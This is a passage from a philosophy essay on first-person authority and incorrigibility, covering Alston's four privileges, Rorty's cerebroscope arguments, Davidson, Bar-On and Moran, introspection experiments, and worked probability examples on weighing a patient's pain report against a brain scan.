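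The argument depends on the assumption that whoever feels a pain is in pain, which Langland-Hassan's case calls into question. If Tatiana could feel a pain that was Krista's alone, then "I am in pain" would also need some support from what she knew about the connection, and the two beliefs would differ less. David Armstrong went further, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. He compared introspection to a scanner inside the brain and thought that somebody else's mental states could in principle be connected to it, which would give a person direct awareness of another mind. On that view, special access results from how people's brains happen to be wired.

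### Likeness between brains

A decoder doesn't connect two brains in this way. When one trained on some people works on others, as the colour decoder did, it shows that the same kind of state goes with similar activity in different brains, not that two people share a single experience. The decoder may have been trained on recordings of Ann's brain in March and then identify red when Ben looks at a tomato in June. Ann's experiences in March ended before Ben's began, so his can't be one of hers. Similarly, a blood test developed on one group of patients can show that a new patient has the same disease, but not that he has somebody else's fever.

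Recording Ann and Ben at the same moment wouldn't show that they share an experience. If the decoder printed "red" for both, they could still be having two similar experiences. Evidence of a shared experience would have to come from a physical connection between their brains, as it does for the twins.

Suppose engineers used the output of the woman's decoder to stimulate her husband's brain, so that the words "I don't want to move to Leeds" ran through his head as well. He would have the same kind of thought as hers, but it would be a separate thought. Unless he knew about the device, he might even conclude that he himself didn't want to go.

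## Incorrigible reports and whether anyone else could correct them

The husband would be right that those words had gone through his head, but wrong about what he wanted. Once the engineers told him about the device, he would probably accept the correction. So other people can sometimes correct a sincere report of a wish. It is harder to say whether they could ever correct a sincere report of a pain or a passing thought. Incorrigibility is the claim that they couldn't. It is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that people never make mistakes about their own minds.

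### Alston's four privileges

Alston separates these claims by using a standard analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows something if she believes it, is justified in believing it, and is right. Each claim concerns statements about her own present mental states:

- *Infallibility*: she cannot believe such a statement without knowing it to be true.
- *Omniscience*: such a statement cannot be true without her knowing it.
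- *Indubitability*: she cannot believe such a statement while anyone has grounds for doubting that she knows it.
- *Incorrigibility*: she cannot believe such a statement while someone else shows that it is false.

Each becomes a claim of privileged access when one adds that nobody else is in the same position regarding her mental states. The word "cannot" is essential. A man who has never been wrong about his headaches is not necessarily infallible about them, just as a chess player who has never lost is not necessarily unbeatable.

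One of the four can hold without another, even for something as simple as an itch. Rosa, for example, might be unable to believe she has an itch unless she has one, yet fail to notice some of her itches when she is engrossed in a film. She would then be infallible about her itches but not omniscient. Her brother Sam might be omniscient about his itches, noticing every one, but still be fallible because he sometimes mistakes a tickle for an itch.

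Suppose Sam sometimes mistakes a tickle for an itch. If nobody could prove him wrong, he would be incorrigible despite his mistakes. His family might still have grounds for doubt, perhaps because he starts scratching whenever someone mentions fleas, and then his beliefs would not be indubitable. If his mistakes left no trace, his beliefs would be indubitable but still sometimes false. If a scanner could tell his tickles from his itches, he would no longer be incorrigible, but he would still be omniscient.

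Infallibility guarantees incorrigibility, since nobody can show that a true belief is false. Alston also treats indubitability as a weaker form of infallibility, but this is less clear. If a usually reliable doctor wrongly told Rosa's family that she imagines her itches, they would have grounds for doubting her belief that she itches, even though that belief could not have been false.

Being unable to doubt something is not a privilege. Alston points out that small children often can't imagine that their parents are mistaken, but this does not make them better judges of what their parents say. If people were too partial to themselves to question their own reports, their certainty would be a weakness.

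### Sensations, passing thoughts and motives

Alston quotes Hume as claiming both infallibility and omniscience about "actions and sensations of the mind". The nineteenth-century philosopher William Hamilton extended omniscience to desires, holding that nobody can want something without knowing it. In 1963, Sydney Shoemaker called reports of pains, mental images and thoughts "incorrigible", by which he meant that they could not be mistaken. Alston calls this infallibility. Ayer made a weaker claim about thoughts and feelings. A person may be wrong about them, Ayer says, "but still his word is sovereign", because others are not entitled to say he is wrong as long as he honestly disagrees.

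None of the four claims is plausible for motives. Alston describes a mother who keeps her daughter at home so that the girl won't become a rival. The mother sincerely denies this and says she only wants to protect her daughter. She has a desire she doesn't know about, so she is not omniscient, and she is wrong about what moves her, so she is not infallible. Her friends have good reason to doubt her, and a friend who had watched her for years might be able to show she was mistaken.

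The woman in the scanner could be wrong in the same way about why she doesn't want to move. She might blame the weather in Leeds when the real reason is that her mother-in-law lives there. It is much harder to see how she could be wrong about the words she has just said to herself. But Alston mentions a general argument against infallibility that would apply even there: to know that she is in a certain state, she has to apply a concept to it, and people can misapply concepts.

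Alston thinks that a more modest privilege, self-warrant, is the easiest to defend. Self-warrant means that a person's belief about her own present mental state is always justified, simply because it is a belief of that kind. The belief can still be false, and someone else may be able to show that it is, so she could have this authority without being incorrigible.

### Armstrong's distinct existences

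David Armstrong presented the best-known argument against infallibility in 1963. He argued that a person's belief that she is in pain is distinct from the pain itself, and that if two things are distinct, it is logically possible for either to exist without the other. So she could believe that she was in pain when she wasn't, which rules out infallibility, and she could be in pain without believing it, which rules out omniscience.

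The obvious reply is that some beliefs contain the states they are about. Pauen (2023), in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege*, reports that David Chalmers and Brie Gertler defend a limited infallibility for such beliefs. If someone attends to an experience and thinks "*this* is happening in me now", the experience itself fixes what "this" refers to, so the thought is true whatever the experience is. But this works only because the thought has so little content. Calling the experience a pain classifies it, and the classification could be wrong. Pauen notes that scientists need these more definite reports.

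Armstrong also argued that such reports can be wrong because speaking takes time. By the end of the sentence "I am in pain now", the speaker is relying on memory for how she felt at the beginning, and memory can fail. Tortoreto (2024), in *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility*, agrees with the philosopher Frank Jackson that this does not count against the privilege, which belongs to what a person believes at a moment and not to the sentence she utters. That is a fair defence of the belief, but other people usually have only the sentence to go on, and a report of a passing thought comes after the thought has ended.

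Even if Armstrong's argument from distinctness is sound, it proves only that error is logically possible. Laws of nature might still prevent error, just as they prevent water from running uphill. The argument is also compatible with incorrigibility, since the woman might sometimes be wrong about her pain without anybody ever being able to show it. To challenge incorrigibility, one would need a way to detect her mistakes.

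### The cerebroscope

Philosophers had already imagined an instrument that might do this. In the 1950s, U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart argued that sensations are brain processes, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. Herbert Feigl, who defended a similar identity theory, imagined in 1958 an "autocerebroscope" that would let someone watch a magnified image of his own brain activity while he grew angry or listened to a tune. Paul Meehl devoted a long essay to it, "The compleat autocerebroscopist", which *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl* lists under 1966 as a thought experiment on Feigl's theory. (Steven Rose's cerebroscope is a descendant of this device.)

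Rorty (1965) recounts an exchange between Smart and Kurt Baier about whether a person should believe an instrument that contradicts his report of his own experience. Smart thought that people accept each other's reports of experience because they have nothing better to go on. Until there is a good theory of the brain, they follow a rule that, normally, "what Smith says goes". Baier replied that no theory could change this. An EEG machine might reveal that Smith was lying about his pain, but it could never show him that he was mistaken in thinking he was in pain, because such a mistake is inconceivable. Baier concluded that talk about experiences and talk about brain processes must have different subjects.

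Smart conceded that no gadget attached to his skull could make him withdraw the statement that he was in pain when he felt a pain. If the gadget showed nothing in common between the brain processes that accompanied his pains, he said he would give up the identity theory instead.

Rorty finds it more interesting to imagine that the theory has been very successful. For years, the same brain process has accompanied pain in everybody, and doctors now relieve pain only by acting directly on the brain. Then a man called Jones burns himself. He behaves as if he were in pain and the encephalograph shows the usual process, but he thinks he feels no pain. He is not lying, because he is watching the screen and wants to know the truth.

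According to Baier, Jones must be right. Rorty answers that, at most, a person *who knows what pain is* cannot be mistaken about it, and that Jones may not be using the word as other people do. Jones might admit that he feels something but insist that it is quite unlike what he feels when a pin pricks him. Rorty sees no way to tell whether Jones is then misjudging his sensation or judging it correctly and giving it the wrong name. Other people can therefore set aside any report that is strange enough by doubting whether the speaker understands the word, and calling him infallible is "an empty compliment".

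This is a good answer to Baier, but it doesn't show that the encephalograph is right about Jones. Rorty trusts the encephalograph because he thinks Jones is more likely to have misunderstood a word than an entire science is to be wrong, and he admits that many people like Jones would cast doubt on the theory. It is also less convincing to say that Jones misunderstood the word if he used it normally for forty years and his reports began to conflict with the readings only this morning.

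The encephalograph faces the same calibration problem as a decoder, since scientists could have learned which brain process goes with pain only from sincere reports. Rorty accepted that the instrument would have to start this way, but not that its authority would always depend on reports. In his example, children learn the word "pain" from a portable encephalograph that murmurs it in their ears whenever the right process occurs. At first, the right process is the one that goes with sincere reports from people who learned the word in the old way. Eventually it is whichever process the machine responds to, just as a metre came to be whatever matched the standard metre. People could then tell a sincere speaker that her training had failed and that she did not yet understand what pain is.

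A community could adopt this practice, but it might be a mistake. A patient who was suffering while the machine registered no pain would still want an anaesthetic, whatever she had learned from the machine to call her suffering. If her doctors refused to give her one, they would have changed how they used the word "pain" without learning anything about how she felt.

### Rorty's mark of the mental

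In a 1970 paper, Rorty turned this idea into a theory of what makes something mental. Tortoreto explains that Rorty separated mental events, such as thoughts and sensations, from mental features, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. According to Rorty, only the events make the mind seem like a separate realm, and nobody would have come up with the mind-body problem if people had merely noticed that they had beliefs and desires and acted on them.

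Rorty defines incorrigibility in terms of what people accept as evidence. A person's belief that *p* at a certain time is incorrigible if there is no accepted procedure whose result would make it rational to believe that *p* was false at that time. The argument then goes like this:

1. Sincere reports of thoughts and sensations are incorrigible in this sense, and no other reports of particular events are.
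2. This is what makes thoughts and sensations mental.
3. It depends on which procedures people accept, and science could give them a new one.

Therefore science could bring it about that thoughts and sensations were no longer mental.

The first premise concerns reports of particular events, so "2 + 2 = 4" is not a counterexample, even though nobody has a procedure for overriding it. Reports of beliefs and desires are only nearly incorrigible, because later behaviour can override them. If the woman said she didn't want to live in Leeds, but then turned down a better job in London to go there, her friends could reasonably conclude that she had been wrong. Rorty thinks such reports are harder to override the more they resemble reports of an episode. For example, "I felt a stab of dread when you said Leeds" is harder to override than "I have always hated the north".

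According to Alston, something may be impossible because of logic, the laws of nature or a norm, as when we say that a team can't win without scoring. By varying this and other details, he arrives at 34 versions of privileged access. On Rorty's account, other people cannot correct a report of pain because of a norm, and norms can change. In *More On Incorrigibility* (1974), Rorty compares being mental to being a capital crime. A legislature can change the law so that there are no longer any capital crimes.

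The comparison also shows the limits of the conclusion. When a country abolishes the death penalty, people still commit murder there. Similarly, if doctors began to overrule reports of pain, those reports would no longer be incorrigible, but pains would hurt as much as before. One could say that pains were no longer mental, or that incorrigibility had never been what made them mental, and it is hard to see what difference the choice would make.

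Tortoreto defends Rorty's definition but rejects the idea that science could eliminate the mental. If a brain scan showed that someone was thinking of her mother when she said she wasn't thinking of anything, we would still want to know why she had lied, and could explain it only in terms of her thoughts and wishes. This is a good reason to keep talking about minds, but Rorty's claim concerns sincere reports, not lies. Tortoreto's more relevant example is a patient who consistently reports intense pain, though the best scanners find no activity in the brain regions associated with it. Tortoreto thinks her report should stand. Most doctors would probably agree, but Rorty could accept that this is current practice and still expect it to change.

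Tortoreto also thinks that incorrigibility fits the case of the Hogan twins better than privileged access does. If both sisters can feel one girl's pain, neither has exclusive access to it, but on this view no test could correct either of them about it. But if they did share a single pain, and one said that it burned while the other said that it throbbed, each would have some evidence against the other.

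Finally, Tortoreto suggests that incorrigibility comes in degrees. Someone who feels vaguely melancholy may be beyond correction that she feels something, but not about exactly what she feels or what caused it. This fits ordinary experience well. Tortoreto also includes blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things they say they cannot see, and calls it "quasi-incorrigible". But an experimenter can discover that visual information is guiding a patient's behaviour when the patient has no idea of it. There is no report of the state for anyone to correct, so it is misleading to describe it as even partly incorrigible.

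### Experiments on mistaken reports

Pauen observes that scepticism about strong claims for introspection has grown since 1977, when the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a review of how people misreport what influences them. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position when asked to explain the choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

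Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned this interpretation in 2014. The shoppers probably compared the stockings one after another and tended to favour the last pair they looked at. If so, position affected only the order of comparison, and a shopper who denied choosing a pair because it was on the right may have been correct. The study also concerns the causes of a choice, and a shopper can be wrong about why she preferred the last pair without being wrong that she preferred it.

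Experiments on choice blindness come closer to testing people's reports of their own preferences. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting those they said only afterwards that they had noticed. Many gave reasons that could not have influenced their choice, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none.

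This is striking evidence that people can sincerely invent their reasons, and the experimenter could prove that they had. But the participants were explaining a choice they had made a few seconds earlier, so they may have forgotten which face they preferred. The experiment doesn't show that they were wrong about their preference when they pointed. Whether people notice the swap also depends on how they go about the task. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 and had a trained interviewer help participants describe some of their choices in detail. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps, far more than without it, though the interview may have improved their memory of the face rather than their insight into the choice.

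The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are unreliable even about their present experience. In one demonstration, a person looks straight ahead and slowly brings a playing card in from the edge of her vision, trying to identify it without moving her eyes. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre the card has to come before they can identify it. Many had believed they saw a wide area clearly all at once. They were wrong about a general feature of their visual experience, though, which is different from being wrong about whether something looks red right now.

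Schwitzgebel gives an example involving a single passing state, anger. His wife says he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He reflects honestly, finds no anger and says so, but he thinks she is usually right, because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind. This is an anecdote, and a defender of incorrigibility could say that he was merely inclined to be angry, or that he became angry when she mentioned it. But most couples will recognise the case, and if he accepts her correction, it is hard to insist that his first report was beyond correction.

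In a 1942 survey, 70.7% of 277 American students said that they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When Schwitzgebel put the same questions to 124 students in 2001, a much smaller proportion said so. It seems more likely that at least one of the groups was wrong about its own dreams than that dreams had changed. But people report dreams only from memory, so this evidence, too, does not show that reports of present experience can be wrong.

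Pauen's main example does concern the present. People with Anton's syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, are blind but insist that they can see. They describe a tie on a psychiatrist who isn't wearing one, and a window in a room that has none. When the psychiatrist offers a left hand to shake, they hold out their right. They have severe damage to the visual cortex, and they describe what one would expect to find in a consulting room. Pauen concludes that the best explanation is that they have no visual experience but sincerely believe that they do.

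If that is right, even reports of present sensory experience are corrigible. One could object that the patients are hallucinating, in which case they do have visual experiences and are wrong only about the room. Pauen answers that people who hallucinate after losing their sight, as in Charles Bonnet syndrome, give much more individual descriptions, and that researchers could look for signs of hallucination in the brain. These points make Pauen's explanation more likely but don't quite prove it. But refuting incorrigibility requires only evidence good enough to justify correcting the patient, and here several independent kinds of evidence support the same conclusion.

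The same method sometimes supports the person's report. Badly wounded people under great stress may say that they feel no pain. Pauen points out that mechanisms in the spinal cord can stop pain signals from reaching the brain, so there is good reason to believe them, even if an observer might think that they must be in shock and unaware of how much they hurt.

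## First-person authority without infallibility

First-person authority is a presumption that people are right about their own states of mind, and it can survive many corrections. A husband may come to accept that he was angry about the dishes, as his wife had said. The next evening she will still ask him how he feels, and she will believe his answer unless she has a particular reason to doubt it.

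Most philosophers now accept that people have authority about their own mental states and that they can still be corrected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any still think that people are infallible about all their mental states. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), which opens with the 1984 essay "First Person Authority", Davidson says we should expect mistakes about beliefs and desires because they are dispositions that show themselves in many ways over time. Yet he thinks that a person keeps a special claim to be right about her own attitudes even when somebody has overturned that claim on a particular occasion.

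Courts similarly presume that defendants are innocent, though everyone knows that some are guilty. Philosophers disagree about what justifies the presumption that people are right about their own minds, and their answers affect how much of a person's authority a decoder could take over. A weather forecaster has authority about tomorrow's rain because she is usually right, and she would lose it to a machine that was right more often. The chair of a meeting has the authority to close it, and a machine would not acquire that authority by predicting to the second when she would do so.

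Suppose Joan works at a bank and has spent a week considering a job offer from another firm. A decoder far better than any that exists, with an excellent record on other people's intentions, prints "Joan intends to leave her job". Joan sincerely says she hasn't decided. She could accept the printout as a forecast that she will eventually resign, since people often end up doing things they don't yet intend. Taken literally, though, the printout contradicts her, because it means she has already decided to leave and hasn't noticed.

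### Being right more often

The simplest reason to believe Joan is that people are usually right about such things. Ryle thought this was because they have more evidence, and Davidson reports that Ayer once compared a person speaking about his own mind to an eyewitness, whose word counts for more than hearsay. Other philosophers think people have a more reliable method of knowing their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes "inner sense" accounts, in which one part of the mind monitors the rest. In some versions, it copies the content of a state into the person's belief about that state. Someone who believes that it is snowing would then come to believe that she believes this, with little chance of mistaking it for a belief that it is raining.

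McHugh (2008), in *Self-Knowledge in Consciousness*, rejects the idea of an inner sense but gives an example of how reliable people can be about their own experience. Someone looks at a tree and judges that its leaves are yellow. If her brain were in a vat and a computer were feeding it false signals, she would be wrong about the leaves but still right that she seemed to see yellow ones. McHugh calls this security rather than infallibility, because mistakes are possible but don't happen easily. McHugh claims it only for conscious episodes, such as making a decision, not for lasting states such as intentions. So Joan might be wrong that she has no settled intention to leave, even if she could hardly be wrong that she isn't making a decision now.

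Davidson finds the comparison with an eyewitness unsatisfactory. It doesn't explain why each person should be an eyewitness to only one mind. It also misdescribes what people do, because they often speak about their attitudes without any evidence. It would be odd to ask Joan for her evidence that she hasn't decided. And a court will disregard an eyewitness who turns out to be short-sighted or prejudiced, but Davidson thinks nobody loses all special claim to speak about their own attitudes.

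Sydney Shoemaker objects to inner sense for another reason. If self-knowledge came from a detector, a rational person could have a broken one. She might notice herself taking an aspirin without knowing she was in pain. Shoemaker thinks no rational person could be "self-blind" in this way. Amy Kind replies that, even if this is true, it shows only that rational people can know their own minds, not how they do it. They might still do it with a detector.

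If authority depends on accuracy, it can pass to a machine. People once judged whether they had a fever by how hot they felt, and now they trust a thermometer. Similarly, if decoders proved better than people at detecting settled intentions, a decoder's result would have more authority than a person's statement "I haven't decided." Joan might lose her authority about her intentions but keep it about her passing thoughts, if she were still more accurate than the decoder about those.

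### Being understood at all

Davidson doubts that any special source of information could explain first-person authority, and looks instead at how people understand one another's speech. Suppose a man says "Wagner died happy". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who knows that a speaker holds a sentence true, and knows what he means by it, knows what he believes.
2. A hearer has to infer what the speaker means from the way he uses his words.
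3. The speaker doesn't have to infer this, because his words get their meaning largely from his own regular use of them.
4. A hearer could not interpret him at all without presuming that he generally knows what he means.

When a speaker sincerely states a belief, there is a presumption that he knows he holds it, but no similar presumption that his hearers know he does.

Davidson's best example is of two people who have no language in common and must learn to talk to each other. Suppose one says "mip" whenever gulls land on the beach. The other can conclude that "mip" means gull, or perhaps bird. If she assumed that he was constantly misusing his own word, she could never find out what it meant. Davidson allows that speakers can sometimes be wrong about their own words, since the meaning also depends on the clues they have given their hearers. But only the hearer has to infer what the words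 mean, and that inference would be difficult if spelled out.

This may explain how Joan knows what she means by "I haven't decided", but the decoder's users already know what she means and doubt whether it is true. Davidson's argument assumes that speaker and hearer both know which sentences the speaker holds true, which is already a large part of knowing the speaker's mind. If two sisters never misunderstood each other, each would still have an authority about her own plans that the other lacked. Davidson also sets aside pains and other sensations, so his argument would need extending to explain why a nurse believes a patient who reports pain.

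Even so, the argument implies that a very accurate decoder could correct people now and then, but could not replace the general presumption that they are right about what they believe. Engineers label brain signals partly by relying on what people say, which works only if people generally know what they mean. If a decoder contradicted almost everything that people sincerely said about their beliefs, the engineers should conclude that they had mislabelled the signals. A decoder could still be right about Joan, because one false report among thousands of true ones doesn't make her impossible to interpret.

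The case would be different if having an intention depended on the person's own judgement. Hossein Khani (2021), in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, argues that it does in Davidson's theory of intention. On this view, if Joan hasn't judged that leaving is the thing to do, she doesn't yet intend to leave, even if her brain activity looks just like that of people who go on to resign. The decoder would have detected a strong inclination and mislabelled it as an intention.

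### Speaking from the state itself

Wittgenstein suggested that when a child learns to say "It hurts", the words take the place of crying. Some philosophers have concluded that "I'm in pain" is no more true or false than a cry, and so can't be mistaken. Byrne, in *Review Essay of Dorit Bar-On’s Speaking My Mind*, points out that people say things like "If I'm feeling sick, I'm trying to disguise it". If "I'm feeling sick" were only a longer way of saying "Yuk!", this sentence would make no sense.

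In *Speaking My Mind* (2004), Bar-On avoids the problem by distinguishing the sentence from the act of saying it. The sentence "I'm in pain" is true if the speaker is in pain and false if she isn't. But when she says it, she normally expresses the pain directly, as she would by crying, without relying on evidence. Bar-On calls this act an avowal.

Her example is a girl called Jenny who says "I really want the teddy!" Jenny could have expressed the same wish by reaching for the toy. Jenny's listeners take her to be expressing a wish she has, and her words name that wish, so they already take what she says to be true. They don't first have to consider how good she is at observing her own wishes. But they can be wrong about her, because an expression can occur without the state that normally produces it. A patient may say "Ow!" when a dentist puts a frightening but harmless instrument in his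 mouth, although he feels no pain.

Byrne objects that this only moves the problem. If it is puzzling why listeners presume that Jenny wants the teddy, it is just as puzzling why they presume that she is expressing a wish for it. A birdwatcher can express what she sees by saying "I see a red cardinal", yet nobody strongly presumes that she is right. Bar-On does need to explain the difference, but the example is weaker than it seems, because the birdwatcher would be mistaken about the bird, and her companions would be slower to doubt that something looked red to her.

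The comparison with crying works best for a sensation that the speaker is having now. *Speaking My Mind*, a review of the book (Owens, 2007), describes avowals as first-person, present-tense statements about occurrent states. "My knee hurt last Tuesday" isn't one, since nobody can cry out today from last Tuesday's pain. The speaker is relying on memory, and her diary might be a better guide. If someone says "I resent my brother" only because her therapist has persuaded her that she does, she may be right, but she is relying on the therapist's evidence rather than directly expressing resentment.

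Joan's case is awkward for a similar reason. "I'm torn" could express her indecision as directly as a sigh. But "I have no settled intention to leave" denies that she has a certain state of mind, and it is hard to see how anyone could directly express the absence of one. The decoder's users could therefore accept that she feels torn and still believe that part of her has decided.

Where the account does apply, a decoder would not take over the speaker's role. Joan's toothache might cause a printout as reliably as it causes her to groan, but the printout is not something she does. If she says "My tooth hurts" and the same words appear on a screen, both are signs of her pain, but only her statement is a complaint. The decoder could still give her listeners a reason to doubt her by showing that she was like the dentist's patient.

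### Making up one's mind

Moran (2001), in *Authority and Estrangement*, uses an example to show that people want more from each other than accurate reports. A lender asks a borrower whether he intends to repay a loan, and the borrower replies, "As far as I can tell, yes." He may have studied his own character carefully, but he has only predicted what he will do, when the lender was asking him to commit to repaying the money.

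Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, distinguishes two kinds of question that a person can ask about her own mind. "What was I about to do?" is theoretical, and she answers it by discovering something, while "What am I going to do now?" is deliberative, and she answers it by deciding. Many questions about belief are also deliberative. People often answer them by looking at the world, as in the example of the woman and the snow, and Moran argues that they are entitled to do this because what they believe is up to them. If someone finished weighing the reasons and then had to investigate whether she believed her own conclusion, she would not have been making up her mind.

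One of Moran's examples is the desire to change jobs, which depends on what the person thinks of the two jobs. If she learned that the new one involved heavier lifting and more toxic surroundings, she would normally stop wanting it. A headache is different because no fact about the world could show that she ought not to have one.

The readout on Joan's screen is evidence about Joan, not about whether the new job is better than the old one. If she reads it and says "Then I suppose I'm leaving", she is predicting her decision instead of making it. She could instead reconsider the reasons and decide to stay. The readout would then be out of date, even if it was accurate when it appeared.

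Moran also describes someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to take a job. It comes up heads, which means taking it, and he thinks of tossing it again to make sure. But a second toss can't make him any surer, because the first one settled the matter only if he let it. If he dislikes the result, he may learn something about what he wants, but he learns it by vividly imagining himself in the job, which the coin only prompted him to do. The decoder might help Joan in the same way. She might be dismayed to read that she intended to leave, and so learn something that wasn't in the printout.

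Joan still can't ignore the evidence about her own behavior. Moran considers a person who announces that he is going to bed at midnight, though he never keeps such resolutions. He can't reasonably reply, "True, I never do, but I'm going to bed at midnight." If Joan has decided four times to stay at the bank, and each time applied for another job within a week, she has to take that into account before she promises her manager anything. A decoder could add to this evidence and might predict her resignation better than she could, but the decision to resign would still be hers to make.

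### Learning one's own mind from someone else

Relying on the printout would also alienate people from their own attitudes, which is the estrangement in the title of Moran's book. Moran's example is a patient in psychoanalysis whose analyst tells her that she feels betrayed by a certain man. The evidence convinces her, but when she thinks about the man himself, she can't see that he has betrayed her. She can report the feeling, as the analyst can, but she can't endorse it. She might even say that the feeling has no basis but that she evidently has it.

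Better information would not end her estrangement. Moran imagines a person who knows all her attitudes at once, with perfect accuracy and without inference, through a kind of telepathy directed at herself. She would still be estranged if her attitudes did not depend on what she thought about the people and things they concerned. Joan would be in much the same position if she had to consult a perfect decoder whenever she wanted to know what she intended.

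Moran uses this to answer philosophers who expect a future science of the mind to replace first-person authority altogether. Suppose somebody asks Joan for the quickest way across town. She thinks about the traffic and says that avoiding the tunnel saves time but makes it easier to get lost. If her word never settled what she believed, she would have to look at the screen to find out whether this was her opinion, and she could never finish a piece of reasoning. The argument is persuasive against replacing everybody's authority about everything, but it doesn't protect any particular statement. Moran accepts that people can set aside a speaker's authority on a particular subject, as the analyst does.

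Moran's account works least well for attitudes the person already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes Nishi Shah and David Velleman's objection that considering a question may produce a new belief instead of revealing an old one. Suppose the printout appears at nine o'clock and Joan, after thinking hard, decides at ten past to stay. Her decision settles what she intends from then on, but it doesn't show that at nine she had no intention of leaving, so the decoder may have been right. Her original answer, that she hadn't decided, was partly a claim about the past week, and her later decision can't make that part true.

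People also cannot always settle what they feel by deciding what to think. A woman who has studied the accident statistics may conclude that flying is safe and still be afraid when the plane takes off. Moran would call this a failure of the normal connection between what a person thinks and what she feels, but such failures are common. A decoder that detected her fear would be more useful to her doctor than her judgement that flying is safe.

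The account also explains little about sensations, as Moran acknowledges. Joan can make up her mind about the job but not about whether her tooth hurts. If she learned of the pain from a screen, without feeling anything, it would be strange to say that she had failed to commit herself to it. Someone who accepts Moran's account of intentions could combine it with Bar-On's account of pain. In *Expression and Self-Knowledge* (Bar-On and Wright 2023), Crispin Wright defends a pluralist approach, and Bar-On replies that it faces difficulties that a single account in terms of expression avoids. A single explanation would be neater, but people use the word "authority" for both pains and intentions without assuming that the two have much in common.

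## When the decoder and the person disagree

A doctor whose patient says one thing while a brain scan indicates another has to decide what to believe, whatever explains first-person authority. The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont raised the problem in 2006, in *Brainreading of perceptual experiences*. On the traditional view, if a woman reports seeing a pink elephant, nobody is entitled to deny that she is having a visual experience of one, even if there is no elephant. De Vignemont pointed out that brain imaging might let a scientist know what the woman is seeing or hallucinating as well as she does, or better, and asked which of them would then have more authority.

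In a later chapter, *Knowing other people's mental states as if they were one's own* (2010), de Vignemont accepts that people can detect one another's pain, though not in the way they detect their own. But this special access doesn't make a patient more reliable than a scan, so the doctor also needs to know how often each of them is wrong. Premise 3 of the argument against mental privacy holds that a decoder could become as reliable as people's own reports.

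### A conflict in numbers

Suppose a patient sincerely says that she isn't in pain, but a scan indicates that she is. Suppose also that she was as likely to be in pain as not before the report and the scan were considered, and that sincere reports are right 98% of the time and the scan is right 90% of the time, whether or not the person is in pain.

If 500 of 1,000 patients like her are in pain, 10 of those 500 will mistakenly deny it, and the scan will detect pain in 9 of those 10. Of the other 500, 490 will correctly say they are not in pain, but the scan will wrongly indicate pain in 49 of them. In total, 58 patients will deny pain when the scan indicates it, and only 9 of them will be in pain. The probability that this patient is in pain is therefore 9/58, or about 16%. The doctor should believe her, though with less confidence than before the scan.

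If the scan were right 99.5% of the time, it would detect pain in nearly all of the 10 and give a false alarm for only two or three of the 490. When the scan showed pain, the probability of pain would then be about 80%, and the doctor should believe the scan.

The accuracy a scan needs to outweigh a person's report also depends on how common pain is among patients like her. If she has just had an operation after which nine in ten patients are in pain, the odds of 9 to 49 become 81 to 49, so even with the 90% scan she is about 62% likely to be in pain. But if she is having a routine check-up, where only one in twenty patients is in pain, even the 99.5% scan leaves the probability at about 18%.

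The calculation also assumes that the patient and the scan err independently, meaning that, once we know whether she is in pain, a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. This could easily be false, because a sedative might both cloud her judgement and weaken the brain response that the scan depends on. If the scan then detected pain in only 4 of the 10 patients who wrongly denied it, and still gave 49 false alarms, the probability of pain would fall from 16% to about 8%.

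Average accuracy can mislead too. People may be right about their pain 98% of the time overall but only 70% of the time while coming round from an anaesthetic. If the scan were still right 90% of the time and indicated pain that a groggy patient denied, pain would be about 79% likely. A doctor could therefore have good reason to overrule that patient then, but not an hour later.

### The calibration argument

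These examples assume that the scan is accurate, but researchers would have to measure its accuracy. For a state such as pain, they usually train and score a decoder on people's reports. Every disagreement then counts as the decoder's mistake, so no score can show that the decoder is more accurate than the reports.

Suppose again that reports are right 98% of the time, and that a scan is scored by how often it agrees with them. A scan that was right 99.5% of the time would score about 97.5%, and a perfect scan would score 98%. A decoder that reproduced every mistake people make in their reports would score 100%, although it would be the least accurate of the three.

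The argument concerns only what a score can prove. A decoder might already be better than people at detecting some state without anyone being able to tell. *On the primacy and irreducible nature of first-person versus third-person information* (2017) defends a stronger claim, that at the current level of science, people's own accounts are the only information available for analysing the felt contents of experience. If so, nothing could show that a decoder is better than they are. But researchers can test a decoder in several ways without assuming that each report is correct.

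### Looking for a tie-breaker

A decoder can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Suppose a volunteer receives 1,000 mild electric shocks and presses one of two buttons after each to report whether it hurt, but her finger slips 20 times. If the slips are random, the decoder will learn mostly from the 980 correct answers. It may then classify her brain activity correctly even when she pressed the wrong button.

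Averaging doesn't remove a consistent mistake. If she has always taken a strong tingle for pain, every strong tingle in the training data has the same wrong label, and the decoder will learn to make the same mistake. Even if her mistakes were random, scoring the decoder against her answers would count its corrections as errors. The researchers could deal with this by repeating the shocks on which she and the decoder disagreed and giving her more time to answer. If her careful answers usually agreed with the decoder, they would have reason to trust it over her quick ones. Her careful answers would still be the standard, so this method could not show that the decoder was more accurate than they were.

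Other evidence can help decide between a person and a scan. Suppose the patient who denies being in pain also holds one arm stiffly and flinches when a nurse touches it. If each sign is four times as likely when someone is in pain, and the two are independent, the odds that she is in pain rise from 9:49 to 144:49, a probability of about 75%. The scan and the signs together now outweigh her report, which the 90% scan could not do alone.

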